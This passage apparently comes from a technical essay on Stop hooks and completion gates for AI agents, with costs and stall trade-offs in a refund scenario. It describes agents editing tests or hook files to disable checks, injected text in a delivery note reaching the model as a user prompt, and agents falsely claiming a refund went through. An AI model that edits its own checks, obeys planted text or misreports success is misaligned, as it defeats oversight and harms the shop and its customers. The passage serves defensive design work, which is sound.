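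Even a scripted check can examine the wrong evidence. In a tutorial for its Azure SRE agent, Microsoft sets up a Stop hook in which a model checks whether the agent's reply ends with a fixed completion phrase. If the phrase is missing, the hook sends the agent an instruction to add it. The example demonstrates how hooks work, but its check relies entirely on text the agent writes. A script that runs a project's tests has a milder version of this problem if the agent can edit the tests.

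The condition about the verdict is harder to meet. In Claude Code, a Stop hook that crashes or times out lets the agent stop. Developers can set many other hooks to block the action on failure, but that setting has no effect on Stop hooks. Anthropic explains that blocking would send Claude back to work, and Claude can't repair a hook that won't run. Claude Code also overrides the hook after eight continuations in a row, though the count restarts whenever Claude calls a tool. Without such a cap, an impossible condition might trap the agent in a loop.

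The agent may also be able to change the hook itself, because both products can load hooks from files in the project folder, which a coding agent often has permission to edit. Codex skips a changed hook until the user reviews it. This keeps a malicious hook from running, but it also means that changing a hook can switch off a check. Administrators can install managed hooks, which users can't turn off in their own settings. They should also store the hook scripts where the agent can't edit them.

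The reason a hook gives for blocking can also carry an attack. According to OpenAI, Codex turns that reason into a new user prompt. If a script copies an error message into the reason, and the message quotes a customer's delivery note, as Cypress did in Mikhalev's experiment, any text planted in the note reaches the model as if the user had written it. A fixed message such as "no refund found for this order" avoids this.

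More fundamentally, a Stop hook controls when the agent stops, not what it claims. Once Claude Code reaches its cap, the agent can still claim in its last message that the refund went through. The shop's own software should therefore rerun the check after the agent stops and use the result to set the case's status. Orzechowski and colleagues' gate works similarly, withholding the agent's report until the condition holds.

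### Tasks without a clear postcondition

For many tasks, no postcondition covers everything the user asked for. Suppose the employee asks for a fair summary of this month's complaints. Code can check that the summary exists and mentions every complaint, but not that it is fair. A model could judge fairness, but it would have to read the complaints, which strangers wrote and which could contain injected content. The software can at least report which requirements it has verified and leave the rest for a person to check. Tasks like this may also be more vulnerable to termination poisoning, since the attack prolonged runs less in the LoopTrap tests when answers were easy to check.

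Even when a task can be checked, the criterion may be incomplete. The postcondition that Mansoor and colleagues print for activating a customer covers the account's status and activation time but not the welcome message, although the task requires exactly one. This may explain how the agent could score 100% on success while 20% of its runs had duplicate side effects. The refund postcondition has a different gap, since $\varphi$ would still hold if a hijacked agent made a perfect refund and also sent out the customer list. Checking completion therefore can't replace defenses that examine the agent's actions.

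When an action has delayed effects, the system's designers must choose what counts as "done". For example, a card refund may take days to reach the customer's account after the provider accepts it. Checking that the money arrived proves more than checking that the provider accepted the refund, but waiting for it would keep the agent running for days. The software can instead let the agent stop, label the refund as pending and schedule another check, claiming success only once the money has arrived.

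### Costs and stalls

The gate's overhead can be modest. In Orzechowski and colleagues' study, it added 5% to 17% to model spending for the two models with direct billing, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The separate program used about 0.2 seconds of processor time per task per minute.

Writing the criteria task by task probably takes more work. Orzechowski and colleagues had a model reconstruct the operator's contract from the user's request, and it succeeded for all 112 requests. But these came from only two templates, so the result may not hold for requests that users write in their own words.

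A strict gate also turns some good work into stalls. Compared with StateFlow, Goal-Autopilot made 253 fewer false claims of success but also 213 fewer true ones. Let $f$ be the loss from a false success compared with a stall, and $b$ the benefit of a confirmed completion compared with a stall. On these figures, Goal-Autopilot is the better choice if

$$253\,f > 213\,b, \quad\text{or}\quad f > 0.84\,b.$$

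A false refund confirmation probably meets that test. A weak first draft of a report, which the employee will read anyway, may not.

An attacker can cause stalls deliberately. If the courier invents a fraud investigation, the agent may refuse to make the refund however often the gate sends it back. The run then ends as unverified, which is better than a false success because the employee can see that the case is still open. But the courier avoids repaying the shop until someone deals with the case, which was his aim. If he can do this to hundreds of orders, he can also leave the employee with too many cases to review.

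Deng describes a stall as recoverable, but that depends on what happens next. If the same agent gets the case back with the same note, it may refuse again. If the employee has already approved a refund, the shop's software could look up the payment and issue the refund itself, without reading the note. In other cases, a person needs to check the ledger and the register of investigations before reading the agent's explanation.
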